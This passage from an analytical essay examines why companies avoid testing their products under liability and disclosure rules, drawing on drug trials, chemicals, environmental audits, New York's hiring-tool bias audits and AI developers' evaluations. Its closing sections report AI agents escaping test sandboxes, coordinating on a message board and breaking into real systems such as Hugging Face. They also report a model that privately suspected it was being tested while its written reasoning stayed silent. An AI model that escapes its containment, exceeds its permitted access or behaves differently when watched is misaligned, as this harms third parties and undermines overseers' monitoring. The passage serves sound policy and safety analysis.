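In the earlier example, this duty could make the company look for the danger. The company refused the free study because victims had only a 30 percent chance of winning if it stayed ignorant. If the duty to test raised that chance to 60 percent, staying ignorant would cost $12 million on average, compared with $10 million for doing the study and fixing the product, so the company would do the study. The threshold is 50 percent, where the expected damages equal the cost of the fix.

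In a lawsuit over a test that was never run, someone has to show what the test would have found. This is harder for an AI evaluation than for a standard test of a car's fuel tank, because the evaluation's result can depend on how hard the evaluators tried. A developer could argue that a reasonable evaluation would have missed the danger, and there would be no result to disprove this.

Willful blindness is a narrower doctrine for people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of danger and declines a test probably doesn't meet the first requirement, even if it declines for the reasons in the models. The doctrine fits a manager who has seen worrying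 early results and cancels the rest of the study.

Company directors have a separate duty to keep themselves informed. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks. The leading recent case, Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), arose after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it.

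An AI company's board might face a similar claim if it never asked about dangerous capabilities. But the standard is low, because the board only has to try in good faith to have a reporting system. A board that receives a short safety report every quarter will probably meet it, even if the evaluations behind the report are weak.

These rules also affect who inside a company learns about test results. A company can be liable for what its ordinary employees know, so keeping a finding from the chief executive doesn't necessarily protect the company. But to win punitive damages from a company in some states, such as California, a plaintiff generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct. This can give a company a reason to keep its leaders from learning what its researchers know.

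### Why liability can discourage a company from policing itself

The law professor Jennifer Arlen analyzed a similar problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that is liable for its employees' crimes may not respond by monitoring employees more closely, because monitoring deters some crimes but also makes the government more likely to discover the rest.

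Suppose employees commit 100 offenses a year, and the government detects 20 of them and fines the company $1 million for each. If the company polices itself, the number of offenses falls to 60, but its investigations expose half of them. The company then pays $30 million in fines instead of $20 million, even though it has prevented 40 offenses.

Raising the fine makes this worse. At $2 million per offense, the company pays $40 million if it doesn't police itself and $60 million if it does.

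Arlen considered several remedies, including having lawmakers stop prosecutors from using what a company finds or reduce the fine for a company that polices itself. In the example, a company that reports its 30 offenses and pays half the usual fine owes $15 million, $5 million less than if it hadn't looked. A 25% discount wouldn't be enough, because the company would owe $22.5 million, $2.5 million more than if it hadn't looked.

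Arlen and Reinier Kraakman developed this idea in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They proposed lower penalties for companies that monitor their employees, report what they find and cooperate with investigators. Companies would still pay something for each offense, so they would have a reason to prevent it. The government must commit to these reductions in advance, or companies won't count on them when deciding whether to look for misconduct.

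An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to monitor how people use its model. Monitoring helps it stop some misuse, but the logs can also connect the model to the misuse it didn't stop. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer worried about lawsuits might therefore choose the riskier kind of release, which is to publish the model for anyone to download. The developer can log what users do when it runs the model on its own computers, but once the model is published, victims of a cyberattack will often find it hard to prove which model the attacker used.

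### Making AI developers strictly liable

Some legal scholars want to make AI developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Gabriel Weil argues this is necessary because victims can't win a negligence case if the developer had no reasonable precaution available. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find that releasing the model was itself unreasonable.

In the market models, strict liability removed the reason to hide test results. It is less effective in a real court, where victims still have to prove what harmed them. Suppose the victims in the first example no longer need to prove fault, but without the company's own research they have only a 40 percent chance of proving that the product caused the harm. The company then expects to pay $8 million if it skips the study, which is still less than the $10 million it expects to pay if it does the study.

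Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability can make this problem worse. A developer sued for negligence can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, even if it found evidence of harm. Strict liability removes that defense, so evidence about what caused the harm is more damaging. Evidence that the developer knew of the danger can hurt it under either rule, because juries may award punitive damages.

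Strict liability could also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits. Plaintiffs who have to prove negligence investigate a company's decisions and publicize what they find, but they have less reason to investigate if they can win without that proof. Ramakrishnan doesn't consider this decisive, because evidence of bad conduct can increase damages, and it seems unfair to make victims do extra work for the public's benefit.

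The larger problem is a disaster that the developer can't pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion has a model that could do $200 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among three safety programs. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the expected costs under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety program | Cost of program | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost | Total cost including all harm |
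|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive program is by far the best for society, but the developer picks the basic one because it can't lose more than $5 billion. If a test led the developer to remove a 1 percent chance of the disaster, the test would be worth $2 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer.

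Ramakrishnan prefers negligence here because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability entirely. The figures only partly support this view. If courts consider the advanced program sufficient, the developer will adopt it, since it costs $50 million and removes the liability. If courts require the comprehensive program, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million.

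van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about the limits of lawsuits, and recommend safety regulation for harms larger than a company's assets. Weil's answer is to add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has money. This could work if small accidents give warning of large ones. But a developer would then have another reason not to investigate how close a small accident had come to being a disaster.

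US courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI developers soon. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts probably won't do so under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, but Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards stronger testing.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law so that victims rely less on the developer's records. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent on that basis alone. Developers would then gain less from having no record of what they knew, though victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

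He also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer harms someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover the harm, or hadn't hired competent independent investigators. In the first example, the extra damages would have to be at least $67 million for the company to accept the free study. That assumes the company can pay, so Ramakrishnan also considers making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had never hired such investigators.

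He doubts that any of these changes would be enough. Lawsuits usually begin after the harm, and a developer that already expects to go bankrupt may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work before anyone is hurt.

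## Evidence from drugs, chemicals, food, housing and hiring software

Skipped tests are hard to count because they leave no results and usually no record of why the company skipped them. To find out whether disclosure duties discourage testing, researchers need an industry where outsiders can see tests start and stop, and where the duty changed on a known date. Clinical trials of new drugs come closest to meeting these conditions. Ethics boards have to approve any trial on human subjects, and commercial databases track each drug's progress.

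### Drug companies after the 2007 law

The 2007 US law on clinical trials required companies to publish the designs and results of their trials, including the failures, though the FDA rarely imposes the law's fines. Before that, competitors generally knew that a trial existed but not what its results were. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tracked 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012 to test whether companies dropped more projects after the law passed.

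The researchers counted a project as suspended if the company announced that the project had stopped, or if nobody had reported any progress for an unusually long time (five years for most trials). The second condition matters because companies may have quietly abandoned failed trials before the law. On average, companies suspended 11 percent of projects a year. After the law, the yearly rate rose by 12.6 percentage points in the simplest model, and by 4.7 points once the researchers accounted for factors such as the project's age and the number of competitors.

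Other things also changed around 2008, including a financial crisis, so Hsu and colleagues added a second comparison. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals had announced that they would only publish trials registered in a public database. University researchers want to publish, so for diseases where universities ran many of the trials, a lot of detail was already public and the 2007 law changed less. If the law caused the extra suspensions, they should be concentrated in diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials.

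They were, but the difference was small. Where the share of company-run projects was 20 percentage points higher, the suspension rate rose by about half a percentage point more, and the number of new projects fell by 6.5 percent more. At that rate, suspensions would rise by only 2.7 points more for a disease with only company projects than for a disease with almost none. This comparison misses any effect that the law had on all diseases equally, so the true figure could be larger. Still, it is better evidence than the 4.7-point figure, and it suggests that the law reduced testing somewhat.

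Strategic ignorance is one possible reason. A trade journal asked at the time whether the law's new requirements for investigating risks would make manufacturers hesitate to develop any therapy that showed side effects. But Hsu and colleagues think companies were mostly learning from one another's failures. Most drug projects fail, and a company can learn from a detailed report of a rival's failure that its own drug has the same problem.

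Companies' reactions to their rivals support this. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project after its rivals had dropped theirs, presumably because it then faced less competition. After the law, that pattern weakened, and companies with a poor record of advancing their own trials became more likely to follow their rivals out. They responded mainly to failures at companies with good records, whose trials were probably more informative. Companies short of money also reacted more strongly. Fear of publishing their own bad results would not alone obviously explain why companies paid so much attention to whose trial had failed.

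That doesn't rule out strategic ignorance, since the database records that a project stopped but not what its managers feared. Hsu and colleagues also considered whether suspensions rose because the law had put an end to manipulated trials. They found the same increase among companies they judged less likely to cheat, but they couldn't completely rule out this explanation.

The results for patients were mixed. Approved drugs from the most affected companies had fewer serious side effects after the law, but the number of active projects grew more slowly. Patients lose little when a company drops a trial because a rival has already shown that the idea doesn't work, but they may miss out on a useful drug if the company drops a trial too soon.

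### Waiting for somebody else's result

The 2007 law didn't require companies to report trials of drugs that never won approval, which include most of the failures. A new rule extended the requirement to those trials if they were completed on or after January 18, 2017. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) compared company trials before and after the change. A phase 1 trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe in a small group of people, and a phase 2 trial tests whether it works in a few hundred patients.

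| Company-run trials | Before the 2017 rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful phase 2 trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Failed or inconclusive phase 2 trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites in a phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

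The first two rows show the rule's intended effects. Companies published more, and the reporting of unfavorable results improved most. The other three rows show companies testing more slowly and on a smaller scale.

Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting for their competitors' results. Suppose two companies have drugs that work in the same way, so that either both succeed or both fail, and the chance of success is 25 percent. A trial costs $20 million, and a successful drug brings in $100 million. A company that runs its trial now expects to make $5 million. If it waits until the other company publishes, it can skip its own trial if the other drug fails, and it expects to make $20 million, minus whatever it loses by coming second. A duty to publish makes waiting more attractive, because the other company might otherwise hide a failure. Both companies may then wait, leaving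 both drugs untested.

Several details fit this account. Companies were more likely to start a phase 2 trial if drugs with the same mechanism had succeeded, and less likely if those drugs had failed. Only after 2017 were they also less likely to start one when many related trials had finished but hadn't yet reported. The share of trials that universities and other non-commercial sponsors reported within two years rose from 20 percent to about 60 percent under the new rule, but their trials slowed much less than the companies' did, if at all. So the burden of reporting probably didn't slow the companies down.

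This evidence calls for caution because most of it compares one period with another, and trials might have slowed anyway because of rising costs or new technology. The slowdown also began in 2015 and 2016, before the rule was in force. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which officials had announced in 2014, but something else could equally have caused the early slowdown. A company that uses fewer hospitals might also be trying to reveal less to its rivals, which is a different motive from wanting to learn from them.

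If Cunningham and colleagues are right, a disclosure duty can reduce testing even when no company minds publishing a bad result, because each may wait for another to pay for the trial. Polinsky and Shavell's model couldn't produce this effect, because each firm in it made a different product and learned nothing from the others. The remedy would also differ, since protecting a company from the consequences of bad news won't make it test sooner if it is only waiting for someone else's results.

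Companies developing new drugs are also unlikely to practice the kind of strategic ignorance in that model. A company can't sell a new drug without running trials, and the FDA will see the data whether or not the public does, so the company gains little by not knowing. It has more to gain from ignorance once the drug is on the market. Manufacturers promised follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and hadn't completed most of them five years later. That is closer to the case in the models, but it doesn't show that a fear of disclosure held anyone back.

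### Chemicals, old houses and ground beef

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk. This duty depends almost entirely on what the company knows, and doesn't require it to look for such information. Other rules require tests for pesticides and some other hazardous products, but for many older chemicals a company could comply with the reporting duty by having no information to report.

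The law professor Wendy Wagner has written about this problem since 1997, when she published *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997). She argues that people who sue over a toxic chemical need scientific research to show that it caused their illness, and if the manufacturer hasn't done that research, probably nobody has. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, writes that companies can hold off lawsuits by controlling what scientists know about their products. A company that doesn't test therefore escapes the reporting duty and is also harder to sue.

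According to an abstract of her 2004 article on environmental law, reprinted in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, companies resist producing incriminating information when the stakes are high, and also spend money on discrediting public research. Attacking other people's findings isn't strategic ignorance, but the two tactics work well together, because a single outside study is easier to dispute if there are no others.

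Wagner has identified a strong motive. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many tests companies would have run if they could have kept the results private. A long-term animal study can take years and cost a great deal, and that alone may lead a company to skip one if the law doesn't require it.

Under the European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year generally has to supply safety data to register it, and larger quantities require more data. The principle is "no data, no market", so a company without the data loses sales, as an AI developer did under the cautious rule in the earlier example. A company may still have reason to stay below a tonnage threshold, or to submit poor data if it thinks nobody will check. A simple comparison between Europe and the United States can't show how the American reporting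 duty affected testing, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

Home sellers in the United States face a smaller version of the same choice. Anyone selling a house built before 1978 generally has to tell the buyer about any known lead paint and hand over any reports on it, but doesn't have to test for it. Many states have similar rules for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into basements. A seller who tests for lead and finds it has to tell the buyer and, if the sale falls through, the next buyer too. Bar-Gill and Porat's homeowner with water under her foundations was in this position.

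Owners have a clear motive to avoid testing for lead, but many have never tested simply because they never thought of it. Comparing testing rates among owners who are about to sell and owners who intend to stay could help separate the two explanations. If the disclosure duty deters testing, the difference between those rates should have grown when the duty took effect. The lead rule also limits what a seller can gain from ignorance, because it gives buyers ten days to arrange their own inspection, unless the parties agree to a different period or the buyer waives it.

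In the ground beef industry, whether a slaughterhouse learns that its meat was contaminated can depend on its customers' testing. US regulators treat raw ground beef containing the dangerous bacterium E. coli O157:H7 as adulterated, so companies can't legally sell it. Grinders often mix meat from several slaughterhouses. A grinder that tests each delivery before mixing can tell which slaughterhouse sent the contaminated meat, while one that tests only the finished product usually can't. If the contamination is traced to a slaughterhouse that sold meat from the same cattle to other grinders, that slaughterhouse might face a wide recall. It therefore has a reason to prefer customers who don't test deliveries, whatever it does in its own plant. As with lead paint, this is evidence of an incentive, and showing how often companies act on it would require records of contracts and testing.

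### What happened when states protected companies that audited themselves

If companies avoid looking for problems because they fear the consequences, removing those consequences should make them look more often. Many US states tried this in the 1990s with environmental audits, in which a company checks whether it complies with pollution law.

The brewer Coors became the standard example of why companies needed protection when they audited themselves. It investigated its own air pollution in Colorado and reported its findings to the state, which penalized it. Businesses across the country argued that no sensible company would audit itself if regulators and plaintiffs could use the results. Colorado's regulators replied that the case wouldn't discourage anyone from doing an audit.

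States responded with two kinds of protection. An audit privilege lets a company keep its audit report confidential, even in court. Immunity reduces or cancels the penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects, much like the discounts Arlen and Kraakman proposed. According to *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies*, 27 states had passed privilege laws since Oregon passed the first in 1993.

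State environmental audit laws seem to have affected neither how much companies audited themselves nor how often they disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller (1999) report this finding from a National Conference of State Legislatures survey of facilities in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws Have No Impact*. Both worked at the EPA, which strongly opposed audit privileges, so they had a reason to welcome the finding, but the EPA didn't conduct the survey.

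Companies may still have been afraid to audit themselves. A state privilege protected them only partly, because a state can't stop the federal government from bringing its own case. Some companies may have been auditing already, because a violation that goes on for years is expensive with or without a privilege. The survey also relied on what facilities were willing to say about themselves.

The effects may also depend on the type of protection. Data on toxic pollution from industries in different states suggest that some protections reduced pollution by encouraging companies to audit themselves, while others increased it by leaving companies too little reason to avoid polluting. Arlen and Kraakman wanted to keep some penalty for each offense to avoid the second outcome.

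Such privileges have existed for decades, but Hester (2022), in the Syracuse Law Review, says there is still no comprehensive data on whether they encourage good behavior or hinder enforcement. He sees the variety of state and federal policies as a chance to find out. For now, the evidence weakly supports the view that fear of legal consequences was a smaller obstacle to self-auditing than businesses claimed.

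### New York's bias audits

As written, New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, makes testing mandatory for employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

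The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though it isn't proof. The city law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence.

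Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much their recruiters defer to it, which outsiders can't see.

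*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first few months. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits by 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used these tools. Others may have decided that their tools weren't covered, still been looking for an auditor, or had an audit and not published it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption, just as outsiders in Dye's model can't tell whether someone is hiding information or has none to report.

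The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This avoided the audit, but it is different from using a tool and refusing to find out whether it is biased.

Several auditors told researchers, in interviews for a companion study, that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. One employer took down a published audit that had reported impact ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. Withholding an audit could make financial sense. The researchers estimate that the city's penalties come to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. The city requires publication but promises no protection from such cases, so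 an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the penalty.

Other clients came closer to strategic ignorance. One auditor described companies that hadn't collected data on applicants' sex or ethnicity because it was sensitive, and then claimed that their tools couldn't be biased. They may have believed this, but an employer that wanted to avoid a bad result could say the same thing.

### What the published audits left out

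If employers post only flattering audits, the published results should look good. The early ones did, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in *Null Compliance* below 0.8. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) then collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The gap between those two figures overstates the difference in results, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, which can each contain many ratios. If one ratio in 20 were low and each audit had 15 ratios, about 54 percent of audits would include at least one low ratio by chance. The second figure therefore shows that some employers were willing to publish unflattering numbers, but not that employers had become more candid.

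The larger problem is missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several they lacked this information for most applicants. Suppose the tool in the example had also assessed 50 people whose sex was unknown, and all 50 were women. The ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if the tool had rejected them all, and rise to 1.2 if it had advanced them all.

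Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind for the audits that included the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case for each group, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is very unlikely. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent, so there could still be a lot of bias that the audits didn't detect.

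Employers could also satisfy the law with a test from which they learned almost nothing. The city lets auditors use artificial "test data" when there aren't enough real records, and some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores won't systematically favor any group, even if the real tool does. The city also lets employers pool their data with other users of the same software, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. Some of this may be due to auditors' inexperience in a new field, but employers have no reason to complain about an auditor whose methods can't find bias.

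The city did little to check whether companies were complying with its hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

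Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and didn't check whether the hotline was passing them on. It also didn't consistently ask the city's technology office to help judge whether a tool was covered. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and says it will, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

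None of this shows that Local Law 144 reduced testing. Nobody knows how many employers were checking their tools for bias before 2023, and the law probably caused some audits that wouldn't have happened otherwise. But a testing mandate binds only the companies it clearly covers, and the reasons an employer may have for avoiding a test are also reasons to conclude that the law doesn't cover it. A partial remedy would be to require every employer that uses hiring software to file a statement, even if it claims an exemption. Failing to file would then be a violation, and the city would have a list of claims to check.

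From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants about automated tools but won't have to audit them. Courts and the state's human rights commission may, however, consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Unlike New York's law, this gives employers a reason to test if they expect the results to help them.

### When nobody has to be told

Companies in all these cases had something to lose if a result came out. People dividing money in the laboratory experiments mentioned in the first section had no such motive, yet they declined free information about how their choice would affect someone else.

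These participants don't have to report what they learn, and no regulator or court will ask them about it, so disclosure can't be why they avoid finding out. Self-image is a better explanation. Participants who know that the larger payment comes at someone else's expense have to give up the money or admit to being selfish, whereas those who don't know can take it and assume that it did no harm.

The experiments studied students in a laboratory, whereas a company's decision to test usually involves several people, with budgets and lawyers. But the experiments suggest another reason companies may avoid testing, which is that managers want to protect their self-image from bad news. If so, they would avoid testing with or without a disclosure duty, and repealing the duty wouldn't lead them to resume it.

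### Where the evidence is strongest

Only the drug studies show testing fall after a disclosure duty became stricter, and companies' interest in one another's results explains that fall better than fear of publishing their own. The rules on chemicals, lead paint and ground beef establish a motive for staying ignorant, as does Local Law 144. There is good evidence that some employers hid results under Local Law 144, but no measure of whether employers tested less. The environmental audit laws protected companies from their own findings, which apparently didn't lead them to look harder, so these laws are not evidence of an effect or of much of a motive. The experiments show that people avoid information, but for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

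## What AI developers can leave untested or unrecorded

New York's auditors had a formula to follow, but developers of the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves what to test, how much effort to put into each test and which records to keep. Outsiders can see only some of those decisions.

| The developer's choice | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
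| Which dangers to test for | The tests listed in the model report | Tests that someone proposed and the company rejected |
| How much elicitation to pay for | Sometimes the tools and the number of attempts | What more effort would have found |
| Whether to test with safeguards on or off | How the released model behaves | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Whether to test models that only employees use | Very little, sometimes not even that the model exists | Whether anyone tested it before employees started using it |
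| Whether to search old logs | Damage that a victim notices | How much of the logs anyone has read |
| Whether to examine a model's internal workings | Whatever the developer publishes, unless the model is free to download | Whether the developer tried |
| What to write down | Records that come out through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak | Anything that nobody recorded |

In summer 2026, two leading developers found out how much they could miss by not searching their logs.

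### What OpenAI and Anthropic found when they looked

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps without human direction, and weren't supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online through flaws in the company's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

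Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on July 19. The company connected it to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this publicly on July 21.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board.

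OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It started on July 23 and by the next day had found three intrusions, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had been doing hacking exercises in test environments run with an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In one exercise, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations when it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

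The intrusions occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that this search had missed. The batch contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

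Anthropic thought its test machines were offline, so it had no obvious reason to search for break-ins, and its failure to look earlier isn't evidence of strategic ignorance. But for about six months, a law requiring developers to report the intrusions they knew about would not have required Anthropic to report anything. The public learned of these incidents only because the company chose to search and then published what it found.

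### Which dangers to test for, and how hard to try

Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises and has since added harder tests. None of its pre-release tests led it to expect behavior as bad as it found in the logs. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no solution within the systems the model was allowed to attack, but it has now added one.

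Impossible tasks also played a large part in the incident at OpenAI. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A developer could reasonably drop impossible tasks from a test of skill, since they don't help to tell a good model from a better one, but it would then have missed what its agents do when they get stuck.

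Publicity can also affect which tests developers and evaluators choose. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that tests of what a model can do get more attention than tests of what it tends to do. Journalists can write almost the same headline whether a model schemes 1 percent of the time or half the time, so there is little reward for measuring the rate carefully, even though the difference matters a great deal for safety.

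Elicitation takes money as well as effort. In a 2025 forum discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman said he wished companies would do better elicitation, but acknowledged that it was "more costly" than publishing and explaining their existing results.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. A team that tries once will almost certainly see it fail. A team that tries 10 times has an 18 percent chance of seeing a success, and a team that tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance. All three teams could truthfully write "we tested for this", and a reader would need to know the number of attempts to tell them apart.

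The length of each attempt can also affect what a developer finds. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours. At OpenAI, the agents mainly responsible had used an unusually large amount of reasoning. A developer that stopped every test after an hour would have spent much less and might have seen nothing wrong.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it can do, or afterwards, to learn whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need to do both. A developer that tests only the finished model won't know how much damage someone could do after getting around the safeguards or stealing the model. But it also needs to test with the safeguards in place to learn how easily a customer could misuse the product.

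Bowen and colleagues asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into requests that someone making a weapon might send. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Testing only with the questions would have made the two models look equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent of the requests but answered far fewer questions correctly, so testing only refusals would have made it look much like o1.

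The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so for the first test they had to use questions harmless enough for the released models to answer. The results give only a rough idea of what the models could do without safeguards.

Companies had published different safety tests for the models reviewed. For o1, OpenAI had published tests of both the finished model and versions that refused less often. Anthropic had published tests of versions of Claude that refused less often than the released model, while Google had published only tests of the finished Gemini 1.5. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had published no safety tests for its R1 model. Some of these companies may have run tests that they didn't publish.

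By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were running hacking tests with fewer safeguards than their released products had. This was a sensible way to measure what the models could do, but it made the tests more dangerous. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal setup could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in its tests.

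The same risk applies to outside testers. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking.

The economic models in earlier sections assume that a test only reveals information. These tests also harmed other people, so a developer now has an honest reason to run fewer of them or to wait until it has a more secure test environment.

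### Models that only employees use

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in wasn't meant for release, and neither was one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. The incidents happened because the developers were testing these internal models. Outsiders would normally have had no way to know that the tests or the models existed.

Many developers' safety policies focus on testing before public release. METR argues that this is too late for some risks, because before then employees could misuse a powerful model, thieves could steal it, or the model could interfere with research while the company was using it. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities, at the latest, before many employees start using a model. Anthropic has said that employees widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development, so a company can rely heavily on a model before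 the public sees a report about it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers report how internal models score on a few standard tests after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It also suggests reporting the models' tasks, how long the models work without human direction, and how much of their work an expert checks. The paper acknowledges that a company might attract unwelcome scrutiny if it admitted that people rarely checked its models' work. Publishing only a summary would help protect trade secrets, but a regulator that saw the details could still object to them.

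In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that requiring companies to report the findings of risk assessments gives them an incentive to skip the assessments or do them less rigorously, unless the law specifies what an assessment must include. They recommend setting minimum requirements for assessments. They also recommend periodic reports that aren't tied to a release, because developers may rush an assessment when a launch date is close.

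### Looking inside the model

Developers can learn more about a model by examining its internal activity as well as its writing. Roborhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates this activity into readable text. Anthropic used it on a set of software problems and found signs in 26 percent of them that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude's written reasoning didn't mention this. In ordinary use, the figure was below 1 percent.

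This finding makes Anthropic's own safety tests less convincing, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it otherwise would. A developer that never built such a tool would have had nothing like this to report, and its model reports would have looked more reassuring.

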